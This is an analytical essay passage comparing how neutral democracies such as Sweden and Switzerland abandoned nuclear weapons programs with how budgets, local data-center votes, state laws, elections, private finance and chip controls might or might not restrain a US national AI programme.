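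The Swedish evidence supports most of this, but the Swiss evidence is weaker. Swiss voters twice rejected limits on nuclear weapons, which hardly suggests that the public was turning against them. Jonter also writes that both countries invested heavily in launching weapons programs, but Switzerland spent very little on weapons work.

Switzerland stopped without an openly divided governing party, a national swing in opinion or a large research program to cut back, so none of these was necessary for a neutral democracy to abandon its nuclear weapons program. Sweden and Switzerland shared neutrality, dependence on trade and access to American technology, which might explain why they stopped. But because both countries stopped, comparing them cannot show which of these factors mattered, or whether democracy did. Scholars would need to compare them with a similar country that was not a democracy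 or one that continued its program.

Yugoslavia is the closest non-democratic comparison to Sweden and Switzerland, and Lottaz and Iwama include it in their book alongside Europe's neutral states. It stood outside both alliances but was a one-party state under Josip Broz Tito. Tito also put his nuclear weapons plans aside in the early 1960s, so a country did not need free elections or a peace movement to stop. But Yugoslavia started a new weapons program in 1982, twelve years after ratifying the NPT, and did not end it until 1987. Switzerland was still paying a committee to study nuclear weapons in those years, but neither Switzerland nor Sweden resumed trying to build a bomb.

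## Where domestic politics could stop a national AI programme

In the United States, many people besides the president now want to block parts of a national push for advanced AI and have the power to do so, as opponents of the bomb did in Sweden and Australia. In 2026 both chambers of Congress rejected a large request for AI money, and voters in more than 30 places acted against data centers. These refusals have held back particular sites and budgets, but there is much less evidence that they have slowed the national push as a whole.

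A government can pursue advanced AI by funding research, building its own computing centers, using AI in its armed forces, or passing laws that remove obstacles for private developers. Opponents need a different veto to stop each of these. For example, a town can refuse permission for a computing center, but it cannot control how the army uses an existing model.

### From a commission's proposal to the Genesis Mission

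The boldest American proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. MeriTalk reported that the commission's top recommendation in November 2024 was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The commission did not say how to spend the money. A freelance journalist objected in the Obsolete Newsletter that it was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". Commission members were still pressing lawmakers the following February, according to Axios (2025).

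The nearest thing to such a program so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade by combining AI with the computers and data of the national laboratories. It does not aim to build AGI, though politicians and journalists have compared it to the Manhattan Project.

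After a year, Genesis had 297 research projects at 369 institutions and one new supercomputer, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). But Congress has yet to pass the mission's budget for fiscal year 2027.

### Why vetoes might work

A frontier AI project, which aims to match or beat the most capable general-purpose models of its time, depends on many outsiders for annual funding, a site, a great deal of electricity and, often, cooling water. Paper studies like FOA's attract little attention, but people living nearby will notice the construction of a large computing center.

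As with a bomb program, supporters have to win every one of these approvals, and delay gives opponents more chances to block one. The University of Michigan's planned computing center will not open until 2031, after one more presidential election and two more congressional elections.

In a 2019 article, *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas drew on the nuclear record to argue that restraint is possible with AI. He argued that norms can slow the spread of military AI once institutions adopt them, and that organized groups of experts can move governments toward arms control. The second point has some support in Australia, where the atomic energy commission's own scientists rejected the reactor best suited to a bomb. But Maas focused mainly on agreements between countries, so his article only indirectly supports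 the idea that a budget committee or a town could stop a national program.

The main weakness in the argument that vetoes could stop a national AI programme is that American politicians largely agree on the goal. Axios found "a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China" in Washington, whereas Swedish Social Democrats quarreled over whether their country should want a bomb at all. Undén and Thorsson would not have accepted a Swedish bomb on better terms, but many opponents of data centers object to noise, water use and electricity bills, and a developer can sometimes satisfy them by paying more or building elsewhere.

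### One project, stage by stage

Suppose the Department of Energy decided to train its own frontier model. It would ask Congress for $1.2 billion a year and plan a 100-megawatt computing center on a new site. Both figures come from real proposals, though trying to match the leading companies would probably cost far more.

The project could easily stall over its budget. For fiscal year 2027 the White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers refused, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work, which is 39 percent of the request, although the comparison is rough because the Senate figure covers three offices. Meanwhile, the department is spending at 2026 levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Such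 laws usually bar agencies from starting new programs, so the imagined project could not begin until Congress agreed on a full budget.

However, Genesis shows how a program can survive a refusal. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, and companies have promised computing, access to models and other help worth $2.5 billion. Congress would have to look for Genesis's funding in the budgets of many agencies, whereas Swiss spending on nuclear weapons had to appear separately in the budget.

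**Rival departments.** If Congress provides no new money, the project has to take it from other programs. Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Researchers in other fields have the same reason to worry as the Swedish army and navy did, but many of them also stand to gain. When the department offered $293 million for Genesis projects in March 2026, it received more than 5,000 submissions. Genesis can give grants to possible opponents, whereas a bomb program had little to offer the services that lost money to it. A single large model at a single site would leave the department with less to share out.

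**A divided governing party.** The Republicans are split over AI. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, distinguishes a "Tech Right" that wants little regulation from the "MAGA Populists". A similar split held back Sweden's prime minister Tage Erlander, but an American president can do more alone, and Trump created Genesis without a vote. A split would hurt the project mainly when it needed money or a new law.

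A new president can cancel what an earlier president created by executive order, so the imagined project would be at risk after the 2028 election. Gough Whitlam's government canceled Jervis Bay in much the same way. New leaders can also remove restraints. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety.

**A treaty signature.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty forced Australia's cabinet to take a position by a certain date. No treaty asks its members to give up advanced AI, so the project would skip this stage and an American cabinet would face no such deadline.

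A computing center has to deal with local permits, state law and the courts, which hardly affected the bomb planners. The University of Michigan's project shows how this works in practice.

### A township against a nuclear weapons laboratory

The university wants to build a $1.25 billion computing center in Ypsilanti Township with Los Alamos National Laboratory, where American scientists designed the first atomic bombs. The center would start at 50 megawatts and might grow to 100, at which point it could use up to 650,000 gallons of water a day. *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (Giella, 2026) cites a student newspaper's report that the laboratory has confirmed it would use the center for nuclear weapons research. The university says the building is a research hub, not a data center.

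The township board formally opposed the project, but the university is exempt from local zoning and building laws, so the township targeted the project's power supply. In August 2026 it passed a six-month moratorium on major electrical infrastructure, which Gault (2026), in *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium*, calls the latest of its delaying tactics. In September it added a pause on construction so officials could check whether its land rules were adequate for a project of this size, according to LeClaire (2026), in *Ypsilanti Township fight over U-M computing center intensifies with moratorium*.

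Neither measure stopped the university. In November its regents voted 7 to 1 to spend $785 million on construction. They do not expect work to begin until late 2027, so the August moratorium will expire months before then unless the township renews it.

The township has other options. A local attorney has promised to use "every legal means necessary", and will presumably have to challenge the autonomy that Michigan's constitution gives the university. Democrats in the state House introduced a bill in June to end the university's power to bypass local zoning. Michigan voters also elect the regents, but the election is statewide and most voters live far from Ypsilanti.

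A budget decision in Washington might do more than any of this. Los Alamos has committed no money, and its spokesperson told Giella that the classified computing center was not in the future budget plans of the federal agency responsible for nuclear weapons. That center is the part of the project that most resembles a national security program, and it has no federal funding yet. The university could still build a center for civilian research.

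The imagined federal project would probably face fewer local obstacles than the university, because towns and states generally cannot apply their zoning rules to the federal government. It could also build on land the government already owns. The Department of Energy got its first Genesis supercomputer, Lux, running in less than a year at Oak Ridge, another site from the wartime bomb project. A federal center would still need electricity, and local or state disputes over power lines could delay it.

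### What the data-center votes stopped

Private developers have no such exemption, and they did badly on 3 November 2026. Voters decided 41 local measures on data centers in ten states, and the industry lost 40 of them, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down extra reviews for industrial projects. (Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts thirteen states.)

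The votes were less alike than the total makes them look. The table sorts some of them by what they do, using Trapnell's list and two examples from a Semafor report that Merchant (2026) quotes in *A generative election*.

| Effect | Places |
| --- | --- |
| Bans data centers | Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio; Edgewater, Florida; one community in California |
| Bans data centers above 25 megawatts | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio |
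| Keeps one area closed to data centers | Eldorado Valley, Nevada |
| Supports a pause on large data centers | Some communities in Illinois |
| Requires a local vote on any development above $450 million | One community in Wisconsin |
| Adds conditions for companies that want tax breaks | Perry, Ohio |
| Gives an opinion that binds nobody | One community in New Jersey; others in Illinois |

Only the measures in the first three rows clearly keep large data centers out. Some voters rejected a project a company had already proposed, while others acted in advance after seeing what had happened to nearby towns. The tallies count measures rather than projects, so they don't show how much computing power developers canceled or moved elsewhere. A developer that loses in Granville, for example, can look for land in another county.

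The Wisconsin rule closely resembles the Swiss initiative of 1963. If the Swiss government was right that the prospect of a vote discourages investment, the Wisconsin community may stop some projects without holding a vote, because developers will not apply.

Unlike the Swiss in 1962 and 1963, the Americans were voting only on what could be built near their homes. Someone can oppose data centers in an Ohio village and still want the United States to have the best AI, so these results are weak evidence of whether Americans would vote to stop a national program.

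The available polls have the same limitation. In October 2026 Bowling Green State University found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers, but people worried about their electricity bills could favor a ban without wanting slower AI research. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. The poll asked about the two together, so the result does not separate fear of powerful AI from annoyance at noisy data centers. It also does not show which way the issue pushed each voter.

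State governments could do much more than towns. The incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Maine have all called for a pause on new data centers, Ruddock writes. In Georgia, Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates electric utilities, for the first time since 1996. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that state moratoria could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data-center capacity. Moratoria on that scale would be a serious obstacle to a national push, but Goldman was forecasting what states might do, and it expected the pauses to be short.

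### The fight over state AI laws

The government's clearest defeat was over a law to help private developers. Many states have passed their own AI laws, but the industry would prefer one set of national rules. Congress can create these through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republicans also controlled the Senate, but on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the provision. Republican leaders tried to revive the idea in that year's defense bill and failed.

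This is the best American parallel to the split among the Swedish Social Democrats. Trump's party had the votes to pass the provision, but its own members helped defeat it. In December 2025 Trump stopped waiting for Congress and signed an executive order. He could not repeal state AI laws that way, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

Blocking preemption also slowed AI less than its opponents might have hoped. It left states free to regulate developers, but when a state law requires safety tests or reports, most companies can do the extra work and carry on.

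### What the midterms changed

The Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections by a wide margin. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the result. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits the result to Democrats' use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. The exit poll seems to support The Information, but people can call an issue a major factor even if it didn't change their vote. Hashim is probably right,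 since voters were also angry about prices and the administration's conduct, and a swing this large would have happened in some form without AI.

Campaign money is also weak evidence of what voters wanted. According to Gage, political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million, $44.4 million of it from groups that favor safety rules or oppose the industry's power. All 11 candidates whom two of those groups targeted lost, though some would have lost anyway in a Democratic landslide.

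The new Congress will have more ways to obstruct the administration from January 2027. Democrats will control the committees that write the budget, which already refused most of the Genesis request under Republican leadership. WilmerHale expects Democrats to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how the Department of War uses AI in military planning and what limits it observes. Members of Congress could demand documents, which could reduce the kind of secrecy that protected FOA's research but would not by itself stop the military from using AI.

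New laws will be harder to pass. Democrats need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so with 55 seats they would need five Republicans. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump also keeps his veto. To override it, Democrats would need two-thirds of both chambers, including about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. Revell also reports that analysts expect companies' capital spending on AI to remain strong in 2027, which suggests that these analysts do not expect Congress to halt the build-up soon.

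Hashim is more optimistic about legislation. He suspects that within a few months Congress will pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, which is pending in the House. The stronger bill would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and would override less state law. He thinks Trump might sign it, because the defeat could make him doubt the advisers who opposed regulation.

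An approval requirement would be a more direct veto than anything opponents have now, because it would apply to the models themselves and a developer could not escape it by moving to another town. But the agency granting approval would probably answer to the president. Unless Congress wrote the law to cover the government's own projects and gave the decision to an independent body, the requirement could restrain private companies while leaving a president free to build whatever Congress would fund.

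## How advanced AI differs from the weapons these states declined

American companies build frontier AI without asking Congress for the money, whereas Swedish and Swiss officers could not get a bomb unless ministers and parliament paid for it. AI differs from nuclear weapons in several other ways, and together the differences may make the nuclear precedents a poor guide for AI.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that people disagree about AI's dangers. Hatz accepts most of this but thinks the comparison can still be useful, even if it only shows that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Hatz sorts the works into four groups, covering early attempts to control the bomb, rivalry between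 states, international agreements and safety regulation. None of the groups deals with countries that gave up a weapon of their own.

### Private money

Governments paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, but private companies do most of the work on AI and will probably continue regardless of what governments do. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) list this difference first in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of 1940s attempts to put atomic energy under international control.

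In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reported that the offering of 980 million shares raised $81 billion, the most on record. About $79 billion went to the company, roughly 66 times the $1.2 billion that the White House requested, and Congress refused, for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office.

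The Bank of England expects the large technology firms that run data centers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The industry is borrowing more than the British government if chipmakers and data-center operators are included.

Private funding also means that delay helps the developers of AI, whereas it helped opponents of the bomb. Sweden could not get a bomb unless the Riksdag acted, but AI companies can keep developing their systems without any action by Congress. Their opponents therefore have to pass a law, which the industry only has to delay.

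But investors can refuse too. Anthropic is unprofitable under standard accounting rules and has committed to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years, $70 billion of it in the next 12 months. Ortutay writes that some investors were nervous about public hostility to AI and a possible crackdown by the new Congress. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists uncertainty about the pace of data-center construction among the causes of recent swings in asset prices. Local votes against data centers could therefore make it more expensive for the industry to raise money, even if each developer finds another site.

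Investor withdrawal is an unreliable restraint. Investors leave when they expect poor returns, which may have little to do with whether a technology is dangerous. They were not very worried in November, when Anthropic sold its shares for more than the $70 to $78 it had first suggested. Even after a crash, a government or a stronger company could still buy the data centers.

Governments can regulate privately owned industries. Private firms owned part of the Swedish nuclear industry, but the government could still decide what they were allowed to do with plutonium.

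### A weapon and a product

A Swedish bomb had no customers, so Tage Erlander could postpone the decision whether to build one at almost no economic cost. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next, so a government that pauses them immediately gives up income and useful services. The government would also struggle to find a single decision to postpone, because developers make many smaller ones, such as training a somewhat larger model or leasing another building.

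Another difference is that commercial interests helped weaken the Swedish program, whereas commercial success in AI tends to increase military capability. Swedish electricity companies wanted cheap power, which led them to light-water reactors and away from weapons plutonium. But an AI model that writes better software for a bank is probably also more useful to an intelligence agency. This may be the most serious difference for anyone hoping that domestic politics will restrain AI.

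However, nuclear technology also had civilian uses, and governments separated these from weapons. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up weapons but kept their reactors. A state could likewise restrict the most powerful AI models, or particular military uses, without restricting ordinary AI.

One way to draw such a line is to limit the computing power a developer may use to train a model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines an agreement of this kind. It would give governments a definite decision to make about whether to raise the limit. But Finke points out that it would not stop progress, because developers would find better data and methods and get more out of the same computing power.

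Bomb designers could also use less plutonium, and FOA lowered its estimate of how much each weapon needed, but they always needed some. Nobody knows how little computing power a dangerous AI model might eventually need.

### How much time politics has

Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty 14 years after its commander-in-chief publicly called for nuclear weapons. AI is changing much faster. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a harder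 set of tasks.

The table shows how much the time horizon would grow at that rate during some political and practical delays. Finke gives the figures for notice, the American lead and construction.

| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice Finke suggests for leaving an AI treaty | 4 months | 2 times |
| American lead over China | about 7 months | 4 times |
| Fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data center | 12 months | 10 times |
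| Swedish Social Democrats' first postponement, 1956–58 | 2 years | 100 times |

A party that put off a decision on AI for two years would then face a very different technology. When Erlander's colleagues returned to the question of nuclear weapons in 1958, the bomb had changed little and Sweden still could not make one.

The last row is very sensitive to the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A 10 percent error would put the two-year growth between about 70 and 170 times. The horizons were less certain than the doubling time, and one kind of error could change them by a factor of 2.3. The trend may also slow, and a longer time horizon on software tasks does not translate directly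 into military power.

Public opinion would probably still struggle to keep up. The Swedish polls that show the large swing against the bomb were taken eight years apart. Swedes also knew what nuclear weapons had done to Hiroshima, but Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a future technology may cause no such visible harm before governments have to decide how to control it. It may also be unclear when an AI model has become dangerous, whereas a nuclear test is hard to mistake for anything else. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

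Governments can make some decisions quickly. In 1964 the Swiss government took only six weeks to turn down the military's request for research money, because ministers did not have to wait for voters to change their minds. A government could reject its own AI project just as quickly. It could stop a private company this way only if the company already needed its permission.

Construction can also take years, as at the University of Michigan, but Finke cites a frontier data center that a developer finished in about four months.

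### Are chips like uranium?

A large data center is hard to hide, and its chips are scarce and expensive. Many proposals for controlling AI therefore treat advanced chips roughly as the Non-Proliferation Treaty treats uranium and plutonium. The most optimistic of these proposals in Hatz's review is by Baker, who studied nuclear inspections. Baker thinks inspecting AI could become about as manageable as inspecting nuclear materials if governments focus on the chips and develop the methods in advance.

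Suppliers can also use scarce goods to restrain their customers, as the United States did with reactor fuel. In October 2022, the United States began limiting exports of advanced AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building on those controls with a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries that did not join would lose access to the most advanced chips. A country like Sweden might then accept limits on AI to keep its supply of chips, much as Swiss industry came to support the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly to protect its uranium supply.

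Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues on the limits of this comparison. Chips are not radioactive, so a hidden stock would be harder for inspectors to detect than nuclear material. A developer can also copy a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, which is impossible with plutonium. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) emphasizes how cheaply a model spreads after somebody releases its weights. A state would then need far fewer chips to use the model than the developer needed to train it.

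American reactor fuel was also easier to limit to civilian use than AI chips would be. Light-water power plants are poorly suited to producing weapons plutonium, but the same chip can be used to run a translation service or plan an air strike. A chip supplier would have to trust the buyer's promise, inspect the data center or build some control into the chip.

Supply controls restrain countries that are behind in AI more easily than those in the lead, because the United States, a leader itself, is the main country imposing them. But the United States depends on other countries for parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which gives the Netherlands a kind of influence over the leading AI countries that Sweden never had over the nuclear powers.

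### Leaders and followers

When Sweden, Switzerland and Australia ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries already had nuclear weapons and kept them. The three gave up a possible advantage over their neighbors, but they had no lead to give up. Their decisions are therefore weak evidence of whether the United States or China would stop developing advanced AI.

The American lead in AI is also short. Finke puts it at about seven months, while the Soviet Union needed four years to match the first American nuclear test. An American president who copied Erlander's two-year postponement would have to expect China to catch up well before the two years were up, unless China also stopped. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a nuclear arsenal gains little strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. They see no obvious point at which AI stops adding to a country's power,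 so the leading country would have less reason to be satisfied with what it has.

The closest nuclear precedent for a leader in AI is the Baruch Plan. In March 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, a group of American officials and scientists proposed that an international organization control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a modified version at the United Nations in June. The Soviet Union responded within days with its own plan, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

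Zaidi and Dafoe think this failure had more than enough causes, including mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. The American government had largely lost hope by mid-1946. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The researchers expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that attempts the same.

The episode counts against expecting a leading state to restrain itself, but it also shows that people inside its government can seriously consider restraint. Zaidi and Dafoe find that a proposal that would normally seem naive can become official policy for a while if a technology is frightening enough. They caution that this was one case and that a single large shock might have changed the outcome.

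Follower states can still influence the rules, as Alva Myrdal's delegation did in the test-ban and non-proliferation talks. An AI treaty would need technical expertise too. Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, during which a new organization would decide what conditions must hold before developers can safely continue. Smaller countries could supply some of the organization's experts and inspectors.

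To influence an AI treaty, these states would first have to take part in negotiating it. Finke assumes that the members of NATO and China sign, which would include Sweden but leave out Switzerland and Australia unless they joined later. Myrdal's advisers learned much of what they knew from weapons research, and a country that does no advanced AI work may have few people who could inspect anyone else's. Influence over a treaty's wording also has limits, since the nuclear powers promised to work toward disarmament and still have their arsenals.

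### Is there an umbrella for AI?

Swedish officers found it easier to give up the bomb because they believed the United States would protect them. A state that forgoes frontier AI might fear falling behind economically as well as being attacked by a country with better AI, and a military guarantee would not help with the economic problem.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers promises that leading AI states could make to other countries, using controls built into chips to make them credible. For example, the leading states could agree not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, such as highly advanced missile defenses. This would reassure nuclear states and countries under a nuclear umbrella.

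The paper acknowledges that such a promise has a large weakness, because it can cover only technologies that people foresee. If the leaders continue with everything else, the other states may be too far behind to catch up by the time an unforeseen danger appears. An ally could rely on the American nuclear arsenal for protection without keeping up with every improvement to it, but a country that has given up frontier AI would depend on its protector to notice new threats as well as answer them.

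Access to allied models would deal with much of the economic problem. A hospital in Stockholm can use an American model without Sweden having trained one. But a country may go decades without needing an ally's nuclear protection, whereas its banks, ministries and hospitals would use a rented model every day, and the supplier could cut off access within hours. Relying on these models is therefore more like relying on American reactor fuel than on American protection, though the fuel came on better terms because the United States guaranteed Sweden decades of deliveries.

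A government could ask for a similar contract, or keep copies of models whose developers have published the weights. The ease of copying that makes AI hard to control would help here, because nobody can take back a model a country has already downloaded. The copy would soon be out of date, but the hospitals could keep working while the government looked for another supplier.

### National AI in the three countries

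Switzerland has gone further and built a public AI model. ETH Zurich, its sister university EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and code. The project used more than 10 million hours of chip time on Alps, a public supercomputer, and had support from the universities' governing board and the telecommunications company Swisscom (2025).

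The three institutions released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It can handle more than text, works through problems step by step and accepts longer documents, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The supercomputing center CSCS (2026) describes the long-term goal as a "sovereign AI infrastructure" that offers an alternative to commercial models. The canton of Ticino already translates with a version of the smaller Apertus model that a local company adapted for it, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*.

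*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had more than four million downloads by September 2026 but was still less competitive because of weaknesses on important tasks. The difference in resources is a likely reason. At a rough market price of $3 per hour for one chip, 10 million hours cost $30 million. Anthropic's computing commitments for the next year are more than 2,000 times as large, although they also cover serving its customers.

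Apertus helps Switzerland preserve expertise, as the government's old committee on nuclear weapons did, but it does so in public and is already useful. It cannot make Switzerland independent by itself. Ibrahim (2025) reports in *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty* that the country has spent millions to rely less on American technology companies, yet for many people real sovereignty in AI is still out of reach.

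Sweden also has an open language model, GPT-SW3, which the national research center AI Sweden and its partners released in 2023. They designed it mainly for the Nordic languages. In November 2024 a government commission warned that Sweden was falling behind in AI and called for more investment. Australia published a National AI Plan in December 2025. The plan encouraged companies to build data centers, relied mainly on existing laws to regulate AI, and included an AI safety institute.

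All three governments want more AI, and neither the Swiss nor the Swedish AI model is close to the frontier, so it is hard to call their position restraint. Sweden could probably have built a bomb in the 1960s if its leaders had been willing to pay for one. None of the three countries could match the leading AI companies today without spending far more than it does now, and their governments have not had to decide whether they would hold back from building frontier AI if they could.
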